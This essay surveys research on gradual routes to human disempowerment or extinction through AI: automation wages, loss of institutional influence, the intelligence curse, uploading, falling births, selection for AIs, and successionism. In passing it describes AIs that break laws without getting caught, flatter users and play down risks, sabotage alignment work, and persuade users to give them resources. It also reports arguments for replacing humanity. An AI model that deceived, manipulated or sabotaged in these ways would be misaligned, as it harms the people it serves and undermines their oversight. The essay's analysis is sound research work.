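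The comparison with horses shows that a long record of new jobs does not guarantee future ones. It is a poor guide to human survival, because horses are property and their owners decide whether they eat and breed. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that people can own capital, vote and revolt. They also think people will keep wanting human teachers, therapists and barkeepers.

The economist Albrecht adds in *You are not a horse* that demand for human labour would reach zero only if no spending paid for human work at any point in the supply chain. That is hard to imagine, but workers can starve long before then if the remaining jobs pay less than the cost of living.

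### Comparative advantage and its limit

The usual reply to fears of mass unemployment is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Suppose that in a day an AI system can check 1,000 invoices or write 500 letters, and a person can check 100 invoices or write 10 letters. The AI is better at both, but it gives up half a letter for every invoice it checks, while the person gives up only a tenth of a letter. If the person spends the day checking 100 invoices, the AI can check 100 fewer and write 50 more letters. The AI's owner could pay the person 30 of these letters and keep 20. Both gain, since the person would have written only 10 letters working alone.

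However, in the same example, the AI's running cost limits the person's wage. Checking 100 invoices takes the AI a tenth of a day, so if the AI costs $20 a day to run, nobody will pay a person more than $2 for the same work. Comparative advantage determines which job the person should do and ensures that both sides gain from the trade, but the person's gain may be too small to live on. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) finds more generally that once AI can do all work, wages can't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replicate the person's work.

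Let w be the person's daily wage, and r the rent that AI firms would pay for the land and energy needed to keep one person alive. Leaving aside other expenses, the person survives only if:

w + income from property + transfers ≥ r

If the wage is $2 a day and r is $5, someone with no property or transfers is $3 a day short and starves. Someone who owns the land and energy supply they need is safe at any wage, because that property is always worth exactly r a day, however high r rises. So the people in danger are those who own too little and have nobody to support them.

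### Could people refuse to trade with AI?

*Various AI doom pathways* dismisses economic extinction because people, unlike horses, can refuse to trade with AI and carry on as before. Restrepo uses a similar idea in a proof. A group of workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before it existed, so if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, workers as a group can't earn less after AGI than they did before.

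Restrepo notes that the proof no longer holds if production also needs other finite resources, because the zone has to compete with the AI economy for them. A farming community that rents its fields must match what a data-centre company would pay. One that owns its fields can stay, though every owner who stays gives up a larger income. The community also needs water, fuel and metal for its tools, along with courts and police to keep other people or machines off its land. If the government taxes land at its market value, the community has to sell something to outsiders to pay it.

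Refusing to trade is therefore a good option for people who already have enough land and energy and a state that protects them, but a tenant in a city would be giving up the only wage on offer. Restrepo is still fairly optimistic, because AGI could help expand the supply of land and energy and because people own the land whose rents would rise. These reasons are more reassuring about humanity's total income than about people who own no land.

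### When would full automation lower wages?

Economists disagree about whether wages would fall. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe a race between automation, which takes tasks away from people, and the accumulation of capital, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages may rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks that machines can't yet do, but they collapse if human abilities have a limit and machines reach it.

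*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that if a few essential tasks remained that only people could do, workers would move into them, where they would be scarce and well paid. But AI might then learn these tasks too. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), AI learns from data. When tasks complement one another, the economy demands more of the work that people still do. That work generates the data AI needs to learn it, and wages stagnate in the long run. Even if wages stagnated, most workers in rich countries would remain far above subsistence.

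Workers may get little warning of a collapse in labour income, because a job usually combines several tasks and a machine can fully replace the worker only when it can do all of them. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models this by supposing that AI can do a fraction β of all tasks. If tasks are spread independently across jobs, the probability that AI can fully take over a job with τ core tasks is β^τ. People would keep 65% of jobs with ten core tasks when AI could do 90% of all tasks, but only about 10% when it could do 99%, and 1% when it could do 99.9%. Total labour income could collapse even if the few remaining workers were well paid. Everyone else would have no wages to save, so people who had not already bought assets might never be able to.

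Falling wages would slow automation somewhat because, as *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains, firms save less by automating when wages are low. But this slowdown depends on wages falling, so it can't guarantee people a living wage.

AI is unlikely to push wages down to starvation levels within a few years. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, US output is 32% higher by 2030 and wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI. Wages in other occupations grow faster in that case.

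### What current US figures can and can't show

Workers' share of American income is at its lowest in generations. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, which puts the year on track to be the first below half since 1929. Using a different measure, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS, 2026) put labour's share of output at 53.8% in the last quarter of 2025, then the lowest in its series. For the second quarter of 2026, BLS reported that productivity grew at an annual rate of 1.4% and hourly compensation after inflation was 0.1% lower than a year earlier.

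These figures are weak evidence for the starvation scenario. Labour's share of income was about 58% in 1970 and began falling long before modern AI. Common Dreams links the fall to weaker unions, globalisation, corporate consolidation and tax policy. The share also doesn't measure what workers can buy. If national income doubled while labour's share fell from 50% to 40%, total pay would rise by 60%. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would currently reduce the labour share but raise average wages, though wages in some sectors could fall.

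Productivity growth of 1.4% is also unremarkable, and far below the rate expected if machines were replacing people throughout the economy. A steep and lasting fall in wages relative to the price of food, energy and housing would be a much more relevant warning, but a 0.1% dip in real pay is far too small to count as one.

### What else would have to fail

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, accept that full automation could push wages below subsistence, but expect most people to become much richer. They compare humanity's future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens live comfortably, with generous pensions and early retirement. They note that public social spending in developed countries has risen from under 10% of GDP in the early twentieth century to 15–35% today. All three work for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all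 labour as soon as possible, so they have a stake in this conclusion. They concede that people with no capital might starve, but they consider the risk quite small for citizens of rich democracies.

Most people are not citizens of rich democracies. A country without an AI industry might have little to tax, and voters elsewhere might not want to support its population. Brynjolfsson and McAfee note that the poorest half of a society generally owns little more than 5% of its wealth, so private savings wouldn't cover the shortfall. They suggest a dividend modelled on Alaska's, which paid each eligible resident $1,884 from the state's oil fund in 2014.

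A rich automated economy could afford to keep everyone alive. In the example with 1,000 times as much labour and capital, landowners receive 10% of output however large the economy becomes, so a tax of 10% of output would raise enough to rent all the land in the world. But governments might not collect such a tax and spend it on people, since they might have less reason to serve a population whose work they no longer needed.

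If people were priced out of what they need to live, very large numbers could die. Extinction, however, would require ownership, taxation, redistribution and charity to fail everywhere, and farmers who feed themselves to lose their land. Even the shareholders of AI companies would have to go hungry. As long as people own those companies, they will receive the profits from outbidding the poor for land and spend some of them on food. Markets could starve everyone only if people no longer held the wealth, either because AI systems had taken it or because the owners had lost control of their firms.

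Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect people to eventually lose the competition for jobs. But in their scenarios, a misaligned AI in control of the world causes human extinction, and low wages play no part in it.

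## Could people lose control of their institutions without any AI seizing power?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how shareholders, voters and officials could all lose control of their institutions even if no AI ever tried to take it. In this account, companies, governments and individuals hand work and decisions to AI because each gains by doing so, and eventually people have no influence left over the institutions that govern their lives. The shareholders of AI companies would be the last people to go hungry in an automated economy, unless they too had lost control of what they owned.

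### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues call a social system "aligned" if it broadly gives people what they want. Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems are fairly well aligned with people today, but nothing guarantees that they will stay that way.
2. People keep them aligned partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
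3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Economies, cultures and states affect one another, so a loss of influence in one makes further losses likely in the others.
6. If these losses continue together, people will end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

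Most of the argument depends on the second claim. Even dictators need workers to produce wealth and guards to carry out orders, which limits how badly they can treat everyone. Kulveit and colleagues see a similar limit in culture. A belief system that ruined its followers used to decline along with them, but AI systems could go on spreading it. The researchers think people overlook these protections because nobody has ever had to live without them.

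The fifth claim is that the connections that let one institution correct another can also spread harm. Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, but tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence both government policy and public attitudes.

### A state that no longer needs its people

In a hypothetical democracy, taxes on wages fund most government spending. Companies start replacing staff with AI because their competitors are doing so and because they can copy an AI system at once but need years to train a person. Students and employers stop paying for training in skills they expect AI to master, so people fall behind faster. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and the treasury comes to depend on taxing AI companies' profits. A finance minister can then raise more revenue by approving a data centre than by improving a school.

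The government also buys automated weapons and policing systems, partly because its neighbours have them. Ministers no longer have to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives, because they can use drones instead. Surveillance software lets them find the organisers of a protest before it begins. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means. Eventually the law becomes too complicated for anyone to follow without AI.

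Meanwhile, most people get their news, their entertainment and much of their companionship from AI. The companies that sell these systems spend part of their profits persuading the public that further automation is good for everyone. Some customers have become so attached to their AI companions that they oppose any restriction on them.

Voters who have lost their jobs demand and get an income from the state. This solves the immediate problem, but citizens who used to fund the state now depend on it for money. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, since people have protected themselves from the economy by depending on a government that has less and less reason to listen to them. If a later government cuts the payments, people have no work to withhold, pay little tax and can't count on soldiers to change sides.

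No AI in this example disobeys anyone. But ministers and the owners of the AI companies still seem to be in charge, so the example is a much better explanation of how most citizens could lose their influence than of how everyone could.

### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already live on money that their citizens do not earn, mostly from oil. Political scientists call them rentier states. Countries rich in natural resources often have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could have a similar effect everywhere, because a government or company that gets its income from AI would have little reason to spend money on educating people, employing them or keeping them healthy.

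Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of it in the average developed country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies came to supply similar shares elsewhere, they would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun.

However, oil states differ enormously. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, both then had a single autocrat for decades, and both received slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman built public services, and child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the president's circle kept the money, most people stayed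 very poor, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share the wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could detect plots early and defeat an uprising with cheap drones. A ruler who made concessions could also withdraw them once the danger had passed. Drago and Laine put more faith in the example of Norway, which was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. Its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. But a country can't quickly build institutions like Norway's once the money starts to arrive.

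AI could be worse than oil in two respects. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop the rest of the economy. Oil states also need people to work the wells, run the ministries and guard the palace, whereas AI and robots might do all of these jobs.

Military history offers some support for the last point. Drago and Laine cite research on the effects of bronze and iron. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot warriors had bronze weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron allowed large numbers of foot soldiers to be armed, and power became less concentrated. Armies of machines might concentrate power again.

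The comparison is good evidence that governments may neglect people they don't need, but poor evidence that this would lead to extinction. Even in Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell by more than half. The difference between Equatorial Guinea and Oman also shows that resource income alone does not determine how a government treats its people. And some people do very well in every rentier state, so the intelligence curse leads most directly to rule by a small elite.

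### Many small harms and a sudden collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another slow route to catastrophe. It begins with harms that most people would not call existential, such as forged videos, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that these harms interact and gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

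Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake material is so common that people no longer agree on basic facts. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out and people are too suspicious of one another to cooperate. AI systems in hospitals and communications start to fail, governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

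Kulveit and colleagues describe a steady transfer of control, in which people lose their say even though the economy may be growing, crime may be falling and public services may be better than ever. In Kasirzadeh's account, conditions visibly get worse, institutions break down, and nobody need be in control afterwards. The remedies can also conflict. Power grids and hospitals that ran without human staff might survive a crisis better, but they would remove one more reason for institutions to depend on people.

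Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. That helps explain how a collapse could become global, but not why it would kill everyone or why any survivors could never rebuild. Her definition of existential catastrophe doesn't require extinction. A collapse that destroyed power grids would probably also stop much of the AI. Survivors might then be poor and in danger, but they would not be competing with an automated economy for land.

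### The step from disempowerment to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues say much more about how people could lose influence than about why they would then die. In their summary, they argue that the loss of influence "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes" because it would be global and permanent and because human flourishing takes substantial resources. But people need far fewer resources to survive than to flourish.

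The fullest defence is a short passage on "absolute disempowerment", in which people struggle to meet basic needs in an apparently rich economy. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, much as in the scenario where wages fall below subsistence. Companies might also stop maintaining the supply chains that people need, because AI systems had become much better customers. The passage also compares people to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they can neither understand nor influence. But farmed cattle are fed, so the comparison describes permanent disempowerment rather than extinction.

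In a milder version, called relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable while their share of wealth and influence shrinks towards zero. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce and share more art than ever but have little influence within modern states. They consider even this an enormous loss of human potential, so their main conclusion, that humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe, doesn't depend on anyone dying.

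Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, is much more definite about extinction. In 2024 he gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI in a way that led to extinction. He expected most of that risk to fall between 2030 and 2040, with the last survivors dying between 2040 and 2050. In his scenario, automated industries would become able to sustain one another without people, and pollution, exhausted resources or war could then kill everyone. Most accounts of gradual disempowerment lack such physical causes of death, but the 50% figure is Critch's personal judgement, and Kulveit and colleagues do not adopt it.

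Deaths could also come long after people had lost any chance of preventing them. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an estimate by a researcher known as davidad that people might irreversibly lose control in one to five years but not go extinct for ten to twenty, because robots are harder to build than software. Mowshowitz finds this plausible and thinks people would be unlikely to survive for long after losing control. He thinks competition between AI systems makes survival less likely, because no AI would be in a position to spare people. He compares people to monkeys, which survive partly because many humans want them to.

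### Would AI advisers warn people?

If AI systems are aligned, people could ask them where events are heading. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that it is hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could all lose power if they had truthful, superintelligent advisers. The leaders would learn of the danger in advance and have strong reason to prevent it. They are also few enough to negotiate an agreement, and AI could help them reach one.

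The post also questions why competition would force people to give up their property. Companies may have to let AI make decisions without waiting for human approval, but their owners can allow this and still keep the profits. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them heavily. The author therefore expects extreme inequality, and guesses that humans losing all power despite successful alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

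Mowshowitz disagrees about ownership. When the economist Tyler Cowen responded to Kulveit and colleagues by predicting lasting "checks and balances", Mowshowitz objected that many people would deliberately release AI systems to pursue goals on their own, and that those who kept control of their AI would lose to those who didn't. This is a convincing reason to expect people to stop supervising their AI, but a less convincing reason to expect them to lose ownership of what it earns. A fund manager can trade all day without consulting clients, and the gains still belong to the clients. Mowshowitz needs to explain why people would give away the gains as well as the decisions, or why they would lose the power to take them back.

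A warning may also fail to produce cooperation. Governments have had clear scientific advice about climate change for decades and still find it hard to act together. A company's AI might serve the company as an institution rather than the long-term interests of the people who work there or own its shares. Some people might prefer advisers who tell them what they want to hear.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* develops this last possibility into a scenario that its author found more convincing than expected. About twenty leading AI companies compete for customers, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. The AI systems do not seek power, but they flatter their users and play down distant risks, which most customers like. People come to believe that AI systems deserve resources for their own purposes, and this belief also justifies what is already making those people rich. Those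 who insist on truthful AI build fewer companies and control a shrinking share of the economy.

That scenario needs AI that is persistently but only slightly misaligned. According to the post, this is unlikely to last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment throughout the process. They would probably either improve alignment or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which would bring back the danger of an ordinary AI takeover.

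The post also argues that handing decisions to AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent and an aligned AI might govern better. Whether this amounts to disempowerment depends on whether people could reverse the decision. If alignment works well, the adviser objection is a strong reason to expect that at least some people would keep the power to reverse it. The objection is much less reassuring for everyone else, because they would depend on those few for their income and safety.

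### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, accuses both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues of treating society as passive. Their models contain positive feedback, in which each loss makes the next more likely, but in his view they leave out the negative feedback that would slow or reverse the process. People who feel that AI threatens their jobs or freedom may organise against it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI.

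Jedlička predicts conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has harmed. He expects the results to vary between countries because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions. One possible turning point is what he calls a "social singularity", when the mere expectation of extremely powerful AI provokes a reaction strong enough to change how people develop or use it. If countries did take different paths, people in one country could lose control of their institutions without all of humanity losing control.

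The charge that both accounts treat people as passive is partly unfair, since both describe resistance, though it seldom succeeds. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and describes citizens resisting surveillance, but their resistance leads governments to impose more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, but expect automated security forces to make both less effective.

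Timing could decide whether resistance works. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so people will have the most leverage while AI still does only part of their work. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that governments may suppress a revolt and become stronger, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. If he is right, a smooth and unopposed decline is less likely, but there is an added risk of violent conflict.

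People already disagree about how much to delegate to AI. Kulveit and colleagues want cultural norms that discourage overly autonomous AI, while *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* warns that refusing to hand control to an aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Jedlička mentions that some opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike or tried to sabotage new models by corrupting their training data, but accepts that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

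These disagreements are evidence that some people would object, but they show little about whether objections would change anything. Opponents may also struggle to say where delegation should stop, because Kulveit and colleagues describe control passing to AI one task at a time. A minister who asks an AI to draft a tax law has only delegated a task, but if this becomes routine, parliament could lose the ability to write or understand its own laws, and with it much of its power to govern.

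### Is there time to correct it?

A slow process gives people time to study the problem and respond, which a sudden takeover might not. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* therefore recommends leaving much of the work until later, when people will understand the danger better and have more capable AI to help them. If everyone were losing power, almost everyone would have an interest in stopping it.

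But the process might take only five to ten years, according to a summary by Benjamin Todd that Mowshowitz cites, and Mowshowitz thinks the point of no return could come sooner. People also lose the means to respond as it advances. If they notice only after their government has stopped needing them as workers and soldiers, they have little left to bargain with. Relative disempowerment could be particularly hard to notice, because most people might be getting richer.

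Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene. They propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. Governments could also tax AI revenue, limit what AI systems may own and require human oversight of critical decisions. But these measures cost money, so companies would try to avoid them, and countries that adopted them could fall behind countries that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect the measures to be mostly stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

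Mowshowitz is more pessimistic about coordination. He argues that if governments can't agree to pause the development of powerful AI, they are even less likely to control how every company and person uses it. He thinks an aligned AI might find a solution humans have missed, but people would have to ask it before taking irreversible steps, such as making the most powerful systems available to everyone.

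## Is gradual replacement by post-human successors a form of extinction?

People who had lost control of their institutions could still live out their lives and have children. Gradual replacement goes further, because successors take the place of biological humans, perhaps without war or famine. Some people look forward to this. The disagreement over whether it is extinction is partly about what the word means and partly about what people would want to preserve.

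### Merging with machines and uploading

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted a "postbiological" world in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" had taken over. People inherit culture as well as genes, and culture still needs living people to carry it on. Moravec argued that machines do more of the work of sustaining culture every year. Once they can maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA "will find itself out of a job".

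Some people might join the machines by uploading. A scanner would record a brain in enough detail for a computer to reproduce its workings, including memories, skills and values. Nobody has done this with a human brain. Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes what might follow if somebody did. Companies could copy uploaded workers, or "ems", like any other software, and would make huge numbers of copies of the most productive ones. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a thousand or fewer people, and competition between them to push wages down to roughly what it costs to run an em. Biological humans could not compete for jobs and would need investments to live on.

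Moravec saw the change as a matter of consumer choice. In a 1995 interview with Wired, he imagined people buying a robot to clean the house, then one that learns, then one that claims to be conscious. A still more intelligent model would explain to its owners why they should not do some things they want to do. Customers would freely choose each robot without choosing to replace humanity. Even fewer people have a say in Hanson's world, where a few agree to a scan, companies decide how many copies to make, and everyone else has to live with the result.

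Early scans for uploading would probably destroy the brain. Whether the person dies depends on whether the upload is the same person as the original. If a person is a pattern of memories and character, nobody dies, because the pattern continues on a computer. But if a person is a living brain, everyone who uploads this way dies and leaves a convincing copy behind. The case of a scan that does no damage gives the second view some support, because the original would wake up and go on ageing while the copy began a separate life. If that view is right, humanity could go extinct because billions of people chose to upload, each expecting to live longer.

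### Falling births

The human population could also shrink without uploading, if people had fewer children while the number of AIs grew. They might have fewer because AI companions replaced some human relationships, or because children became too expensive. Each couple would decide for itself, so the species could end without anyone choosing that outcome or dying early.

The table roughly estimates how long this would take, starting with a generation of 8 billion and assuming 30 years between generations. Women have slightly more sons than daughters, and some daughters die before they can have children, so if women average one child, each generation is about 0.48 times the size of the one before. If they average half a child, it is 0.24 times the size.

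| Years | Generations | Size at one child per woman | Size at half a child per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| 150 | 5 | 204 million | 6.4 million |
| 300 | 10 | 5.2 million | 5,100 |
| 450 | 15 | 132,000 | 4 |
| 600 | 20 | 3,400 | 0 |

At an average of one child per woman, it would take nearly 600 years for a generation to number fewer than 5,000 people, the threshold for extinction in some forecasting questions. At half a child per woman, it would take about 300 years.

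The calculation treats everyone now alive as one generation, but this matters little, since starting with half as many people would make the population fall below 5,000 only about 30 years sooner. It also ignores parents and grandparents who are still living. If they were counted, the whole population would fall below 5,000 two or three generations later.

The assumption that every community has the same low birth rate for centuries is much more doubtful. A whole country can reach such a low level, as South Korea did in 2018 when its birth rate fell below one child per woman. But a community of 100,000 whose women averaged three children would grow about 1,500-fold in 20 generations, to nearly 150 million. For humanity to die out this way, the few communities that still wanted large families would have to change their minds, lose their children to the wider society or lose the land that fed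 them. People could also reverse the decline as long as enough of them could still have children.

Several things could shorten the process. Mass uploading would reduce the human population at once, and rising prices for land and energy could kill people who owned neither. A population might also fail before it reached 5,000. Estimates of the smallest human population with enough genetic diversity to sustain itself range from about 150 to 40,000, and at one child per woman, generations would fall below 40,000 after about 500 years. Even that is extremely slow compared with most forecasts of AI progress, so falling births would probably cause extinction only if no other effect of AI had already determined whether humanity survives.

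### Selection for AIs over humans

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AIs could displace people through a process that nobody directs. Natural selection does not require genes, only variation between individuals, some resemblance between successive generations, and differences in how fast the variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions because companies adapt models for different purposes, build new models from old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

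Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI never to break the law and another telling its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things the first can't, so it may spread faster. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning only that they help a system spread at the expense of others. A male lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, even though it isn't thinking about evolution. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the term even to AIs that help people build systems that are more intelligent but harder to understand, because people lose some control over those systems.

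Small advantages can add up quickly. Suppose that careful AIs outnumber unscrupulous ones by 99 to 1, but the unscrupulous ones spread 10% faster in each generation. The unscrupulous AIs will be the majority after 49 generations. That would take almost 1,500 years in a species with 30-year generations, but less than a year for software that companies replace every week.

The conditions Hendrycks takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin establish only that selection will occur, not which traits it will favour. People have bred dogs for thousands of years, and most dogs are friendlier to people than wolves are. Customers and regulators could likewise favour honest AIs. Hendrycks replies that a system can succeed by merely appearing useful, and that people will have less influence over later generations if AIs design them. These are good reasons to doubt that buyers will always select for safety,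 but the claim that selfish AIs will win still depends on weak regulation and fierce competition.

Hendrycks also expects competition to remove people from decisions. One reason to keep humans on a team of AIs is that varied groups often make better decisions than a single expert. That reason might eventually stop applying, because people could come to contribute as little to the team as toddlers would to a jury of adults. Nobody would choose this overall trend, since managers would only choose individual systems. It is also unclear from the argument who would die. If the argument is right, AIs would spread in ways that harm people, but extinction would follow only if this deprived the last people of the land, energy or food they need.

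### Four test cases

The philosopher Émile Torres, writing in Salon (2023), distinguishes three meanings of extinction that matter here. In terminal extinction, *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. In final extinction, it dies out and leaves no successors. In normative extinction, there are successors, but they lack some quality they ought to have, such as consciousness.

Finneron-Burns's definition in *‘Humanity’* is stricter in a different way. She takes humanity to consist of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so it can end while members of the species are still alive. In one of her examples, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. People live on, but without complex language, art or science, and she thinks most of us would say that humanity had not survived.

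The table applies these definitions and the forecasters' threshold to four cases. In the third case, all but 3,000 people have changed so much that they belong to another species.

| Case | Terminal extinction | Fewer than 5,000 humans | Final extinction | End of humanity for Finneron-Burns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone willingly uploads, and the scans destroy their brains | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
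| People modify themselves because they would otherwise lose their jobs | Only if they become another species | Only if they become another species | No | Only if they lose their human bodies, reason, culture or flourishing |
| 3,000 unmodified people survive | No | Yes | No | Only if the survivors cannot flourish |
| The last humans die childless among contented AIs | Yes | Yes | No, if the AIs count as successors | Yes |

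The table omits normative extinction because it depends on facts the cases leave open. If the uploads only behaved as if they were conscious, the first case would probably be an example of it. The same applies if the AIs behaved cheerfully without feeling content.

Forced modification is the case in which it is hardest to say when extinction occurred. One biological test of whether two groups belong to the same species is whether they can interbreed. Gradual changes could produce people who could not interbreed with their distant ancestors, even though every child belonged to the same species as its parents. *Homo sapiens* would then have disappeared without any generation being the last.

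None of these definitions includes consent, so they can't settle on their own whether replacement is acceptable. A world in which everyone freely uploads counts as terminal extinction, while one in which people must accept brain implants to feed their families may not count as extinction at all, even though many people would find it worse.

Whether the small minority counts as humanity also depends on circumstances that a head count misses. Finneron-Burns describes survivors, perhaps one man and one woman, who can meet their physical needs and have children but cannot rebuild the population. She thinks humanity has ended in that case. Three thousand people living comfortably among friendly successors might keep their languages and music and do some science, so they could count as humanity under her definition, even though humanity would count as extinct under a forecasting question.

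Sienicki and Sienicki define extinction biologically. They classify it as an existential catastrophe because they assume it would also destroy humanity's future prospects. They accept that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects would have to revise the classification.

### Would good successors make extinction acceptable?

Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes going extinct, which is a process, from being extinct, the state that follows. Someone who objects only to the suffering and early deaths in the process would have little reason to oppose painless, voluntary uploading or a voluntary fall in births.

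Others care mainly about what comes after humans. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war prevents all future lives and achievements. By this reasoning, how bad replacement would be depends heavily on what the successors are like. Little might be lost if they were conscious and lived well, but if they felt nothing, a galaxy full of active machines might be worth no more than an empty one.

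Some thinkers welcome post-human successors. Moravec told Wired that robots would not mean our extinction, any more than children mean the extinction of their parents' generation. The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Finneron-Burns quotes, goes further and argues that if artificial beings could have much better lives than people, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and use the resources to create and support them.

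Some technologists have similar sympathies. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a report that Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life. According to a press report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella organised a symposium on building a "worthy successor", an intelligence so wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended an event for people with this outlook. Those who attended may not share the view, and these anecdotes don't show how common it is.

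Shiller's argument works only if AIs are conscious, which nobody knows how to establish, and if happy new lives can make up for the loss of existing ones. Many philosophers reject the second condition because they think that creating an extra happy being makes the world neither better nor worse.

A weakness of Moravec's comparison with children is that AIs may not be our descendants, even though they would owe their existence to us. *Why I am not a successionist* contrasts the evolution of humans from apes with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and kind, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. They owe their existence to the chimpanzees but are not their descendants. Readers who think the chimpanzees have lost something, however well the llamas behave, have a reason to reject Moravec's comparison.

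**Some writers would accept post-human successors under certain conditions.** Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord both define humanity broadly enough to include some successors. Bostrom writes that changing into another species might be "very desirable", depending on what we became. Ord would count new kinds of moral agents as part of humanity. Carlsmith notes that even an AI takeover would be a smaller loss for the future if the AIs went on to create something valuable, perhaps because they were conscious or shared some human values.

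Others care more about how the change comes about. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* accepts that a much wiser humanity might one day choose to hand over to successors. But it argues that present-day humans have no right to decide this for everyone who might live later, and that most people want their own children to inherit the future. It also argues that supporters defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might be good, then treat this as a defence of whatever kind is likely to happen by default. Most of the post is about why such ideas spread, and one reader objected that it explains its opponents' views psychologically before answering them.

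Either condition can be met without the other. AIs with admirable values could take over by force, and people could freely choose successors with terrible values. Free choice is also hard to verify. An employee who must accept an implant or lose her income has little choice, and *The Memetics of AI Successionism* points out that chatbots have already persuaded some users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. A more capable AI might persuade people to consent to almost anything, in which case even the consent of billions would be weak evidence that they had chosen freely.

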